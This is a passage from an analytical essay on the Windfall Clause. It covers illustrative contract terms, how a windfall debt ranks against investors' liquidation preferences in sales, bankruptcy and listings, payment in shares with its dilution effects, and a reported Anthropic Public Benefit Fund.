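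A Clause that lacked the approval such a charter required could be more vulnerable than the Moelis agreement was. The challenge to that agreement failed because its terms were voidable and the challenge came too late, but a late challenge may still succeed against an act that the charter makes void. An investor might discover the missing approval years later, when a windfall is at stake. Delaware law has a procedure for ratifying defective acts, but a company that regretted its promise would have little reason to use it. The distributor should therefore ask for the investors' written approval at signing, even if the company's lawyers think it unnecessary.

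### What a Clause might look like

The terms below illustrate a cash contract between a company and a distributor. They use the Windfall Function from the 2020 report and add an independent guardian, a body that neither the company nor the distributor controls.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Parties | The company makes the promise to the distributor. The guardian also signs, and can enforce the promise if the distributor doesn't. |
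| Trigger | The company owes a payment for any financial year in which its pre-tax profit exceeds 0.1% of GWP, using the IMF's figure at market exchange rates. |
| Amount | The Windfall Function determines the amount. The company pays within 60 days after the IMF first publishes an estimate for the completed year. |
| Ranking | The payment is an unsecured debt, which the company pays after its lenders and before any dividend. |
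| Affiliates | The profits of all companies under the same control count. The company must get each of them that develops or sells AI to sign. |
| Successors | The company will not merge, sell or exclusively license its main AI business, or place a new holding company above itself, unless the other company takes on the promise. |
| Information | The company gives the distributor and the guardian audited accounts each year, with a calculation of what it owes, even if that is nothing. |
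| Listing | The promise continues after the company lists its shares. |
| Consents | The company attaches the written approval of its preferred holders. |
| Amendment | The company, the distributor and the guardian must all agree to a change, and must publish it 90 days before it takes effect. |
| Remedy | The distributor or the guardian can sue for unpaid money with interest, and the company pays their reasonable legal costs. |

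The term on affiliates is there because a contract doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. The Windfall Function already counts the profits of subsidiaries, but not those of a sister company with the same owner. A founder who controlled both could move the most profitable AI system to the sister company, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest applying the Clause to affiliates. The signatory can't force a sister company to sign, but under the illustrative terms the signatory would owe money on the sister company's profits whether or not the sister company signed.

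The term on successors covers sales of the business. In a merger, the surviving company normally inherits the debts of the company it absorbs, but someone who buys only the assets normally doesn't. A buyer could therefore license the AI models, hire the researchers and leave the distributor with a claim against an empty company. Because this term restricts the board's choice of deals, the distributor would have good reason to hold a share or warrant and rely on section 122(18).

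The distributor would most need information rights before a listing, while the company published no accounts. The NVCA's model agreement gives major investors yearly accounts within 180 days, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and a right to inspect the company's books. These rights end at listing because the company must then give investors only what it has filed publicly. Public accounts would be enough to calculate most payments, though not to check the profits of a private sister company. If the distributor signed the model agreement as an investor, it would also give up, until the listing, a shareholder's statutory right to inspect the books. It would therefore do better to have its own information rights in the windfall contract.

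The guardian makes the promise harder to correct as well as harder to cancel. If the IMF changed its method or the rates proved damaging, a stubborn guardian could block a sensible revision. The parties could let an arbitrator approve technical changes that didn't reduce the expected payments. They would also have to decide who appoints the guardian, because a company that chose both the guardian and the distributor's managers could still arrange its own release from the promise.

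O'Keefe and colleagues named no signatory in 2020, and no AI company is widely known to have signed such a term since. But a private company could sign one without announcing it.

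## Where the Clause meets the liquidation preference

The order in which a signatory pays the distributor and its investors' liquidation preference matters if the company loses most of its value before paying the distributor, or if someone buys the company. A signatory that pays the distributor promptly and stays in business never has to rank the two.

Suppose investors have paid $100 billion for 40% of an AI company. They hold non-participating preferred stock with a 1x liquidation preference. Founders and employees own the other 60% as common stock, and the company has no debts.

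| Company's value | Full preference | 40% as common stock | Investors take | Common holders take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $100 billion | $24 billion | $60 billion | nothing |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion | $100 billion | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $3 trillion |

The investors do better by converting to common stock once the company is worth more than $250 billion. At $5 trillion they convert, so the preference does not affect their payout.

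With participating stock, they would take their $100 billion plus 40% of the remaining $4.9 trillion, or $2.06 trillion in total at that value. The extra $60 billion comes from the common holders but is only about 1% of the company's total value. According to Gunderson Dettmer, preferences seldom determine how shareholders divide the money except in distressed sales.

### A debt of $300 billion

Now suppose the company earns a windfall and owes the distributor $300 billion in cash. Before it pays, the value of its assets falls to $350 billion.

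| Ranking of the windfall debt | Distributor | Investors | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Clause | nothing | $140 billion | $210 billion |
| Ordinary debt | $300 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| Behind the preference, ahead of common stock | $250 billion | $100 billion | nothing |

Without the Clause, the investors would convert and take 40% of $350 billion. If the distributor is an ordinary creditor, it collects its $300 billion first, and the investors take the remaining $50 billion under their preference. If its claim ranks behind the preference, the investors recover their full $100 billion and the distributor is $50 billion short. The common holders receive nothing in either case.

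In general, let *V* be the value of the company's assets, *D* the windfall debt, *L* the preference and *a* the investors' fraction of the company. The amount left after the debt is *S* = max(0, *V* − *D*). The investors then receive:

- if the windfall debt is an ordinary debt: the smaller of *S* and max(*L*, *aS*)
- if it ranks behind the preference: the larger of *aS* and min(*V*, *L*)

The two formulas give the same answer whenever *V* is at least *D* + *L*, which is $400 billion here, because the company can then pay both the distributor and the preference in full. The investors now convert only above $550 billion, where their 40% of what is left after the debt is worth more than $100 billion.

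Real AI companies also borrow, and lenders would probably insist on ranking ahead of the distributor. If the company owed a bank $200 billion on those terms, $150 billion of the $350 billion would be left after the bank was paid. The distributor would get all of that if it ranked ahead of the preference, but only $50 billion if it ranked behind.

Laster (2010) traces the rule that creditors come before shareholders to the nineteenth century in the Court of Chancery decision *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.* A company can't rank preferred stock ahead of its creditors unless a statute allows it, so a charter provision could not by itself put the distributor behind the investors. The distributor would have to agree in the windfall contract to rank behind them.

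A distributor that agrees to wait until investors have received their preference should limit that concession to a winding-up, a bankruptcy or a sale. Otherwise it might wait forever, because a company that stays in business may never pay the preference. The contract should also cap the preference at the $100 billion invested. ThoughtWorks' investors had a preference that grew by 9% a year, compounded twice a year. At that rate, $100 billion would become $241 billion after ten years, leaving the distributor only $109 billion of the $350 billion.

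A court might also decide that the distributor was not a creditor at all. Laster mentions a 1950 Delaware case in which the court treated a security as equity, partly because the company had to pay only if its profits justified it. Payments under the Clause depend on profits too, and a debt that ranked behind preferred stock would look even more like equity. The distributor could reply that it never invested in the company, and that once the company has earned the profits, the Windfall Function fixes the amount and leaves the directors no discretion.

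A higher rank would help the investors only while the debt was unpaid. If the company had paid the $300 billion on time and then suffered the same losses, it would have $50 billion left. The investors would get that $50 billion under either ranking, and the distributor would keep the $300 billion.

### How likely the collapse is

If GWP were $120 trillion, slightly below its 2026 level, the illustrative Windfall Function would require a company to pay $10.8 billion on its first $1.2 trillion of annual profit and 20% of the rest. The company would have to earn about $2.6 trillion in one year to owe $300 billion.

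After paying the distributor and 21% federal tax, such a company would normally keep about $1.8 trillion of that year's profit. For everything it owned to be worth only $350 billion, it would have to lose or spend almost all of that money, and buyers would have to expect the company to earn very little in future.

If investors had valued the company at ten times its pre-tax profit, or $26 trillion, its value would have to fall by almost 99%. Technology shares as a group fell less in the dot-com crash. Laster records that the NASDAQ index dropped 75%, from a peak of 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,278 three years later. After a fall of that size, the company would still be worth more than $6 trillion and could easily pay.

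It could still happen in several ways. The company might have spent its profits on data centres that became almost worthless when a rival found a much cheaper way to run AI. Much of its profit might have been paper gains on shares in other AI companies, which it hadn't sold when the market crashed. Or it might have disputed what it owed and let the debt accumulate. A company with annual profits of $1.5 trillion would owe about $71 billion a year, so four unpaid years would come to $283 billion.

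The danger would be greater under a Clause that used market value and postponed payment, because a sharp rise in the share price could leave a company that had never earned anything with a large debt.

Under the illustrative contract, the payment is based on profit and due within months, so a collapse before payment seems very unlikely. Suppose it happened to one windfall debt in a hundred. Ranking ahead of the distributor would gain the investors $50 billion in that one case, or $500 million on average. But whenever the company stayed healthy, they would bear 40% of the payment, or $120 billion. Investors negotiating over a Clause should therefore care much more about its rates than its rank, and a distributor could offer them the better rank at little cost.

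### Dividends and redemptions

Shareholders could also get paid before the distributor by taking money out while the company still looked healthy. Delaware companies can generally pay dividends only from surplus, which is the value of their assets minus their debts and a usually small sum called capital. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this rule to argue that a company could not lawfully pay its windfall to shareholders first, because a binding windfall debt reduces the surplus. In the example, the debt would reduce the surplus from about $350 billion to about $50 billion.

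They note an exception for "nimble dividends", which a company without surplus can pay from its profits for the current or previous year. They suggest that the contract forbid these dividends until the company has paid what it owes under the Clause.

The surplus rule protects less in a boom, because directors may use the current value of the company's assets, even if its accounts show much less. If the company were worth $5 trillion, its surplus after the windfall debt would be about $4.7 trillion. It could pay out a lot of cash, as long as it expected to be able to pay its debts. If its value later collapsed, the distributor would have a valid claim against a company with little left.

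The illustrative contract is safer because under it the company must pay the distributor before any dividend. That term should also cover share buybacks. The contract should also require the company to set money aside during a windfall year, because nobody can calculate the debt until the year is over.

Some investors also have a redemption right, which lets them require the company to buy back their shares. The ThoughtWorks case shows how little that right can be worth when the company is short of cash. In April 2000 a group of funds invested $26.6 million in ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy expected to list within a year or two. If ThoughtWorks hadn't listed after five years, the funds could make it redeem their shares "for cash out of any funds legally available".

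The dot-com crash ended ThoughtWorks' plan to go public, and the company couldn't afford the redemption. Its board reviewed its finances every quarter and, over sixteen quarters, redeemed shares worth $4.1 million. By April 2010 the funds were claiming $66.9 million. Their expert valued the company's equity at $68 million to $137 million. The funds argued that this was surplus, so the company had to pay them in full.

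Laster, the judge, ruled for ThoughtWorks. He held that "funds" meant cash, or something the company could readily turn into cash, and that a company could not lawfully use them for a redemption that would make it insolvent. Surplus is only a figure on a balance sheet, so a company can have a surplus without having the funds to redeem shares.

ThoughtWorks had approached seventy possible lenders, and the best offer would have raised about $23 million, on condition that all the preferred holders gave up their shares. The funds refused. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2011, finding that the funds had not proved their case even if "funds legally available" did mean surplus. Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012), a law firm's note, points out that the court left the meaning of the phrase open.

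The ruling helps a distributor that is owed cash. Investors in the $350 billion company could not become creditors by demanding a redemption. The company could pay them only from its surplus of about $50 billion, and only as long as it could still pay the distributor. But if the distributor instead held a special share that paid a windfall dividend, it would be in the same position as the ThoughtWorks investors, and might wait years for money the company could not lawfully pay.

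Laster notes that investors who want stronger protection can buy convertible debt. They can exchange it for shares if the company does well, and otherwise the company has to repay it. If the investors in the example had lent their $100 billion as convertible debt, they would rank equally with the distributor. The company would have $350 billion to cover $400 billion of debts, so each creditor would receive 87.5% of its claim. The investors would get $87.5 billion and the distributor $262.5 billion.

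### Selling the company

If a buyer acquires a company's assets, it pays the company, which later distributes what remains to its shareholders. If the buyer acquires the company's shares, it pays the shareholders directly. In a typical merger, the buyer also pays the shareholders, and their shares then cease to exist.

Suppose a buyer offers $5 trillion for the company in the example. The company's assets have a book value of $500 billion, and it has no other profit that year and no unpaid windfall debt. The table leaves out taxes and again uses a GWP of $120 trillion.

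| Form of sale | Company's profit from the sale | Distributor | Investors | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | $4.5 trillion | $671 billion | $1.73 trillion | $2.60 trillion |
| Share sale or merger | nothing | nothing yet | $2 trillion | $3 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues assume an asset sale when they say the price would count towards the signatory's profit. They don't discuss mergers or share sales, in which the company receives no money and may have no profit to report. In such a deal, the shareholders would turn the whole expected windfall into cash before the distributor received its first large payment.

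The difference may be smaller in practice. The Clause would still bind the company after a share sale, and normally after a merger too, so a buyer that expected windfall payments would offer less. If it valued those payments at $400 billion, it might pay $4.6 trillion instead of $5 trillion, and the sellers would bear the cost. But the distributor would still receive money only if the company earned windfall profits.

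Accounting rules could further reduce payments under the Clause if it used the buyer's accounts. After an acquisition, the buyer records the acquired technology at its current value and deducts that cost from profits over several years. If it valued the AI technology at $3 trillion and spread the cost over ten years, its reported profits would be $300 billion lower each year. In the 20% bracket, that would cut the yearly payment by $60 billion.

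Most charters treat all these transactions, except a simple sale of shares, as deemed liquidation events. This determines how the shareholders divide the price, but it doesn't turn the price into profit or make a windfall payment due, so the distributor needs its own terms for a sale.

The charter also treats the proceeds of mergers and asset sales differently. Under the NVCA's model, a merger agreement has to divide the price according to the preferences. If the company hasn't dissolved within 90 days of an asset sale, the preferred holders can require it to redeem their shares with the proceeds, minus certain debts. The legal limits on redemption in ThoughtWorks apply here too, which gives creditors some protection. Those limits don't apply to the price in a merger, because the buyer pays the shareholders and the money never belongs to the company.

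The form of the sale matters less when the company already owes the windfall debt than when the windfall is still only an expectation. A buyer that knew the company had assets of $350 billion and owed the distributor $300 billion would offer about $50 billion for its shares. The investors would take all of it, as they would if the company sold its assets and paid its debts.

### When investors want to sell and founders want to wait

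Investors with a preference may want to accept an offer that would leave the common holders with nothing. Suppose a buyer offers $100 billion for the company. If the company refuses, it has a 10% chance of being worth $2 trillion and will otherwise be worthless.

| Choice | Investors' expected share | Common holders' expected share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $100 billion | nothing | $100 billion |
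| Wait | $80 billion | $120 billion | $200 billion |

Waiting is worth twice as much overall as selling, but the investors do better from a sale. The distributor also needs the company to wait, since it can receive a windfall payment only if the company succeeds.

The leading case on this conflict is *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013). Trados made translation software, and venture capital firms held its preferred stock and had representatives on its board. In 2005 SDL, a company in the same business, bought it for $60 million through a merger that the charter treated as a liquidation. The investors' preference was $57.9 million, so the common holders would have received $2.1 million if the board had not promised managers bonuses for achieving a sale. The bonuses took the first $7.8 million, leaving $52.2 million for the preferred holders and nothing for the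 common holders (Richards, Layton & Finger, *In re Trados Shareholders Litigation*).

A holder of common stock sued. Most of the directors had a personal interest in the sale or were not independent, so the business judgment rule did not protect them, and they had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. Laster found that they had not followed a fair process, but he ruled for them because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its holders had lost nothing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (2013) describes this kind of sale as common.

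Directors could not easily rely on that reasoning to defend the $100 billion sale in the example. The common stock has an expected value of $120 billion if the company waits, so a sale that paid its holders nothing would take something valuable from them. The directors' duty to the common holders would also indirectly protect the distributor, by making it harder for investors to force a cheap sale before a windfall. Directors owe no such duty to the distributor itself, so although they have to keep the company's contract with it, they don't have to preserve its chance of a future payment.

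The Clause could be made to apply to mergers by working like the managers' bonuses in Trados. The company owed those bonuses under a contract, and they came out of the sale price before either class of shareholders received anything. A Clause could treat the gain in a merger as profit and require the buyer to send part of the price to the distributor. In the $5 trillion sale, the distributor would then receive $671 billion whatever form the sale took. This term would cost investors $268 billion, so they would have good reason to resist it.

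Once the company owes a windfall payment, the common holders' interests no longer align with the distributor's. Suppose the company has $350 billion, owes the distributor $300 billion, and could make a bet with an equal chance of doubling its assets or losing them all.

| | Distributor | Investors | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bet | $300 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| Average result of the bet | $150 billion | $80 billion | $120 billion |

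The bet creates no value on average. It moves $150 billion from the distributor to the shareholders, who gain if it succeeds and lose little if it fails. While the company is solvent, Delaware directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they may take large risks as long as the company keeps paying its debts. If it becomes insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on the company's behalf, but by then the money may be gone. The distributor therefore has another reason to insist on quick payment.

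### Dissolution and bankruptcy

A Delaware company that dissolves has to pay its debts, or set aside enough to pay them, before it gives its shareholders anything. If the company in the example gave all $350 billion to its shareholders and nothing to the distributor, the distributor could try to recover what it was owed from the shareholders. No shareholder would have to return more than they had received.

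The company must also make reasonable provision for contingent debts, which depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Before a windfall, the company's whole obligation under the Clause is a contingent debt. Under an optional court procedure, the company offers security for such a debt, and the Court of Chancery decides how much is enough if the creditor objects. The distributor would probably get very little, because a company closing down has almost no prospect of a windfall unless it can sell its technology for trillions of dollars.

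In a liquidation under federal bankruptcy law, secured lenders are paid from the assets that secure their loans. Certain claims, including some wages and taxes, come next, followed by ordinary creditors such as the distributor, and then shareholders. Bankruptcy courts generally enforce a creditor's agreement to rank behind someone else, so a distributor that agreed to rank behind the preference should expect a court to hold it to that.

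A reorganisation, in which the company keeps operating, is more dangerous for the Clause. If waiting to see whether a contingent debt comes due would delay the case, the court estimates the debt's value. The company can then pay the creditor part of that estimate and continue without the debt.

Suppose a company ran out of money years before its breakthrough, and the court valued its promise under the Clause at $1.08 billion, the cost estimated earlier for a 1% chance of a windfall in 41 years. If ordinary creditors received 30 cents on the dollar, the distributor would get $324 million, and the company would owe it nothing more under the Clause, even if it later earned the windfall.

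An AI company that depends on new funding every year or two could plausibly need a reorganisation, and this seems a greater threat to the Clause than a $300 billion debt in a collapsing company. The distributor could ask for a new promise as part of the reorganisation, but it would have little power to insist on one if lenders held most of the debt.

Other creditors might also argue that the promise was never valid against them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law that many states have adopted, as a protection for the distributor if a signatory moves its profits to a related company. But the same law could work against the distributor, because it also lets creditors challenge a debt that a company took on without receiving reasonably equivalent value, if the company was insolvent, had too few assets for its business, or was taking on more debts than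 it could pay. Creditors could easily argue that publicity is not reasonably equivalent value for a promise to give away billions.

The company's finances on the day it signed would be critical, because the model law generally treats a company as taking on a written debt when it delivers the signed contract. The promise should survive if the company had plenty of cash and few debts, but might not if it was weeks from running out of money, so the distributor should keep evidence of the company's finances at the time. Federal bankruptcy law specially protects charitable gifts, but only those made by individuals.

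The distributor might even have to return money it had already received. A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments that an insolvent company made to a creditor in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy, if those payments gave the creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation. A distributor that collected $300 billion and gave it away at once might then owe money it no longer had. It could reduce this risk by holding each payment for three months before spending it.

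### After a stock-market listing

When preferred stock converts at a listing, the liquidation preference ends but the windfall debt remains. If the company in the example listed and its value then fell to $350 billion while it owed the distributor $300 billion, the shareholders would divide the remaining $50 billion in proportion to their holdings. The table ignores any new shares sold in the listing.

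| | Distributor | Original investors | Founders and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before listing, ordinary debt | $300 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| Before listing, debt behind the preference | $250 billion | $100 billion | nothing |
| After listing | $300 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

If investors converted their preferred shares into ordinary shares, no preference would remain, and a distributor that had agreed to rank behind it would again rank ahead of all shareholders. The contract should state this explicitly. If it said only that investors must recover $100 billion first, they might claim that amount even after converting, and the distributor would then rank behind ordinary shareholders.

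Conversion isn't certain, because charters often require it only if the listing raises a minimum sum or reaches a minimum price, or if enough preferred holders vote for it. A company can also stay private for many years. ThoughtWorks' investors expected a listing within two years and still held preferred stock ten years later. An AI company that could raise $100 billion privately might earn its windfall before it listed, while the preference was still in place.

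A listing also ends the conflict between preferred and common holders in Trados. Every shareholder then receives the same price per share in a sale, so the original investors no longer have a reason to accept a $100 billion sale when waiting is worth $200 billion on average. They would get $40 billion from the sale but could expect $80 billion from waiting.

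## Paying in shares instead of cash

If a signatory paid the distributor in shares, it would not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars in cash, and the distributor would gain or lose along with the other owners. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this variant as their best answer to the worry that investors will avoid companies that sign. The company could issue new non-voting shares, grant an option to buy shares at a fixed price, or issue a bond that the distributor can exchange for shares only after a windfall.

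### Dilution

Suppose the AI company from the previous examples is now worth $5 trillion and has 9 billion shares, with preferred investors entitled to 40% and founders and employees to 60%. The company then gives the distributor 1 billion new shares of common stock. The earlier holders have as many shares as before, but each share is now a smaller fraction of the company, which investors call dilution.

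| | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | nothing | 10%, or $500 billion | +$500 billion |
| Preferred investors | 40%, or $2 trillion | 36%, or $1.8 trillion | −$200 billion |
| Founders and employees | 60%, or $3 trillion | 54%, or $2.7 trillion | −$300 billion |

The investors convert at this value, as before. The size of the payment depends on how the promise is worded. Shares equal to 10% of those already issued would come to 900 million, which is only 9.1% of the enlarged company and worth $455 billion.

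Paying in shares makes it easier for the company to survive a collapse, but the distributor gets less. When the company had assets of $350 billion and owed the distributor $300 billion in cash, the distributor collected the full amount and the investors got $50 billion. With 10% of the shares instead, the distributor would have $35 billion and the investors $126 billion. If the company were worth only $200 billion, the investors would first take their $100 billion preference, and the distributor would get $15.6 billion of the remaining $100 billion. If it were worth $60 billion, the investors would take everything under their preference and the distributor would get nothing.

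On the other hand, the distributor's shares can gain value even if the company reinvests everything it earns and never owes a cash payment.

The distributor can't spend the value of its shares until the company pays dividends or someone buys them. Selling $500 billion of stock would take a long time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 and the private share sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, and that this took a large group of banks and seven corporate buyers.

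### Options and convertible bonds

An option would give the distributor part of the company's growth and none of its existing value. Suppose the company is worth $900 billion, or $100 a share, when it grants an option to buy 1 billion new shares at $100 each. If the share price never rises above $100, the distributor has no reason to use the option. If the company's value reaches $5 trillion, the distributor pays $100 billion and receives a tenth of a company now worth $5.1 trillion, for a gain of $410 billion. The distributor wouldn't need $100 billion in cash, because the company could deduct the price and issue about 804 million shares instead.

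A higher exercise price would limit the payment to larger gains. With an option to buy at $400 a share, the distributor would gain nothing if the company was worth less than $3.6 trillion, and only $140 billion if it was worth $5 trillion. This is close to Bostrom's original idea of letting shareholders keep everything up to a very high ceiling.

The company could issue the distributor a contingent convertible bond with a tiny face value, such as $1 million. The distributor could exchange the bond for, say, 1 billion shares once yearly profits passed 1% of gross world product (GWP). Until then, it would be a creditor for only $1 million. The bond would need a very distant repayment date, because if it came due in 2056 and the windfall arrived in 2060, the company could repay the $1 million and owe no shares.

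Exchanging the whole bond at a single threshold would also give the company a reason to stay below it. At a threshold of $5 trillion, the existing owners' stake would fall from $5 trillion to $4.5 trillion, and the company would have to grow to $5.56 trillion before they recovered. The brackets in the Windfall Function avoid this kind of sudden loss. Ten bonds, each for 1% of the company and each with a higher threshold than the last, would make each loss much smaller.

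The parties also need to decide whether to promise a number of shares or a percentage. An option on 1 billion shares covers 10% of a company with 9 billion other shares, but only 5.3% if the company later issues another 9 billion to raise money. A promise of 10% of all shares at the time of the windfall would stay at 10%, so everyone who bought shares in the meantime would have to allow for it.

### Investor rights that a grant can set off

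Anti-dilution rights compensate preferred investors for cheaper new shares by changing the conversion price, which determines how many common shares each preferred share becomes. If the conversion price falls by half, each preferred share converts into twice as many common shares. Under the NVCA's model charter, the usual adjustment is:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (*A* + *B*) ÷ (*A* + *C*)

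Here *A* is the number of shares before the new issue, *C* is the number of new shares, and *B* is the number of shares that the money received would have bought at the old conversion price. A gift brings in no money, so *B* is zero. In the example, the conversion price falls by a tenth, so the investors' 3.6 billion preferred shares convert into 4 billion common shares.

| | No adjustment | With the adjustment |
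|---|---|---|
| Distributor | $500 billion | $481 billion |
| Preferred investors | $1.8 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| Founders and employees | $2.7 trillion | $2.60 trillion |

The investors recover $123 billion of the $200 billion they would have lost. Most of it comes from the founders and employees, who then bear about four-fifths of the cost of the grant.

Some investors negotiate a harsher and much rarer term called a full ratchet, which cuts the conversion price to whatever the new holder paid. For free shares that price is zero, so each preferred share would convert into an unlimited number of common shares. Drafters don't intend this result, but a company whose charter contains a full ratchet would need a waiver before it could safely give the distributor even one share.

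Options and convertible bonds do not avoid the problem. Under the model charter, the adjustment generally happens when the company issues the option or bond, as though the holder had already received the shares. If the number of shares cannot yet be calculated, the adjustment happens once it can. A promise of shares under the Windfall Function could therefore go decades without triggering the adjustment, then trigger it when the windfall occurs.

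Larger investors usually also have a right to buy their proportion of any new shares on the terms the company offers to others. The distributor pays nothing for its shares, so if the investors with 40% of the company insisted on the same terms, they could claim 400 million of the 1 billion new shares for free. Their stake would again be worth $2 trillion, and the distributor would be left with $300 billion. The company could reply that the right covers only shares it offers or sells, not shares it gives away, but it would not want to rely on that argument with $200 billion at stake.

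Investors can waive both rights. Under the NVCA's model charter, an agreed majority of the preferred stock can waive the anti-dilution adjustment for all preferred holders. The company and a similar majority can waive the right to buy new shares, but if any large investor still buys some, the others may too.

A tidier solution is to add the distributor's shares to the list of exempt issues. Both rights already exclude shares for employees, for example, so founders don't need a waiver for every hire. The company would have to keep the exemption in place through each new funding round. The difficulty mostly disappears after a stock-market listing, because both rights have normally ended by then.

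### Whether capital would go elsewhere

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer companies that have not signed the Windfall Clause, because those companies could offer higher returns. If capital moved away from signatories, the companies least willing to share a windfall would become more likely to earn one.

Share prices would absorb part of this effect. Suppose two companies are alike and worth $900 billion each, until one signs a commitment that lowers its value to $810 billion. To raise $100 billion, the company that hasn't signed must sell a 10% stake, and the signatory must sell 11%. New investors pay less for the signatory's shares, so they can expect the same return from either company, and the signatory's existing owners bear the cost. After five funding rounds on those terms, they would own 56% of their company, compared with 59% for the other company's original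 owners.

That is a modest handicap, and it would be smaller if investors thought the promise was unlikely to matter. A cash promise can create a worse handicap if the company gets into trouble. If the company has assets of $250 billion and owes the distributor $300 billion, the first $50 billion from a new investor only covers the shortfall on that debt. Few people would invest on those terms, even if the company had a good use for the money. Paying in shares removes this obstacle because it creates no fixed debt.

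O'Keefe and colleagues go further and suggest that the company could issue new preferred shares whose claim to windfall profits ranks ahead of the distributor's. How much this helps new investors depends on what that claim covers. Suppose they pay $100 billion for shares that would become 10% of the company if it had promised the distributor nothing. The company's value then reaches $5 trillion, and the distributor receives its 10%.

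| What the new shares carry | New investors | Distributor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | $450 billion | $500 billion | $4.05 trillion |
| The first $100 billion, or conversion | $450 billion | $500 billion | $4.05 trillion |
| 10% of the company before the distributor's share | $500 billion | $450 billion | $4.05 trillion |
| The first $4.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

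An ordinary preference, which entitles the new investors to get their money back first, doesn't protect them from dilution in a windfall. They convert to common shares because those are worth more, and the grant of shares to the distributor then dilutes them like everyone else. To avoid the dilution, they need a right to a percentage calculated without counting the distributor's shares, and the $50 billion they save then comes out of the distributor's payment.

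The last row shows the danger of letting the company give new shares any priority it likes. It could sell its present owners a claim to the first $4.9 trillion for a token price. The distributor would still hold the 10% it was promised, but that stake would be worth almost nothing. A court would scrutinize such a sale if the distributor already held shares, but a distributor with only an option or a bond would have to rely on its contract.

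The contract should therefore limit the priority. It could let shares rank ahead of the distributor only if outside investors buy them for cash at a fair price, and only up to the amount paid. It could also cap the total amount that ranks ahead and require the distributor's consent to exceed the cap.

Those limits keep the promise safe, but they put the new investors back in the second row of the table, where nothing protects them from dilution in a windfall. Because the distributor's 10% has to come from someone, O'Keefe and colleagues' answer works for new investors only if the existing shareholders agree to bear the whole cost or the distributor accepts less. They acknowledge that a Clause paid in shares might still distort investors' incentives, and say that if this proved unavoidable, the project might not be worth pursuing.

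Transferring shares at the start would make the cost easier for investors to price. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a proposal for a Sovereign Automation Fund, in which a government or nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies and give people votes and dividends. New investors would know what the fund already owned, so no later transfer would reduce their returns. But buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and directors might resist with a "poison pill", a plan that heavily dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set level of ownership, often 10% to 15%.

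A company avoids both difficulties if it gives the shares away itself. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it would contribute employees' time and about 1% of its equity and profits in some form to its foundation, and it did so the following year.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has since announced plans to set aside a much larger stake. On 18 October 2026, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) introduced a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

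Anthropic filed its final prospectus, which describes the shares on sale, on 19 November. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the filing, puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares. They were worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic had already contributed the shares by the filing date, which implies that the stockholders had approved.

The 5% is based on the number of shares on 30 June, counting everything that could convert into shares. Anthropic has issued many more since. If the Fund's shares were also newly issued, the total after the listing is roughly 19.2 billion shares, and the Fund holds about 4.4% of them.

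The prospectus specifies that the 2% steps compound, which the announcement had left unclear. Each step is a 50% rise on the one before, so a company that grew to ten times the baseline would pass five steps, and the Fund could reach 15%. If each step were instead half of the baseline, the company would pass 18, and the Fund could reach 41%.

| Milestone | Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Most the Fund could have received |
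|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $83.00 | 1.0 | 5% |
| First | $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Second | $186.75 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Third | $280.13 | 3.4 | 11% |
| Fourth | $420.19 | 5.1 | 13% |
| Fifth | $630.28 | 7.6 | 15% |
| Sixth | $945.42 | 11.4 | 17% |

At a share price of *P*, the Fund could have received at most 5% plus 2% for each whole step in ln(*P*/83) ÷ ln(1.5). These percentages slightly overstate the stake it would own, because each grant adds to the total number of shares. After five full grants, the Fund would hold between 13% and 14% if it had kept all its shares and the company had issued no others.

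A milestone counts only if the closing price has been above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the average over the ten trading days before a grant is above it too. Trading was due to begin on 19 November, so no milestone can count before spring 2027. Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. They would have to rise another 40% to reach the first milestone.

Using the share price has an advantage over using the company's total value, because Anthropic could increase its total value just by selling more shares, without making its existing owners any richer. The test in the prospectus does not involve revenue, although Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the additional shares as depending on unspecified revenue targets.

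However, reaching a milestone does not mean that a company has had a windfall, because the milestones are not adjusted for inflation or the size of the world economy. A share price that grew by 7% a year, as an ordinary successful company's might, would pass a new milestone about every six years.

The plan could therefore transfer far more than the Windfall Clause, and much sooner. At $830 a share, ten times the offer price, Anthropic would be worth about $16 trillion before any further grants. If that were 20 times its pre-tax profits, it would be earning about $800 billion a year, or 0.6% of GWP. Under the illustrative Windfall Function, it would owe about $7 billion a year. Those payments would be worth perhaps $140 billion at the same multiple, whereas the Fund could own shares worth about $2 trillion.

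But the Clause would require its payments, and Anthropic's board can decline to make any further grants.

### Who controls the Fund

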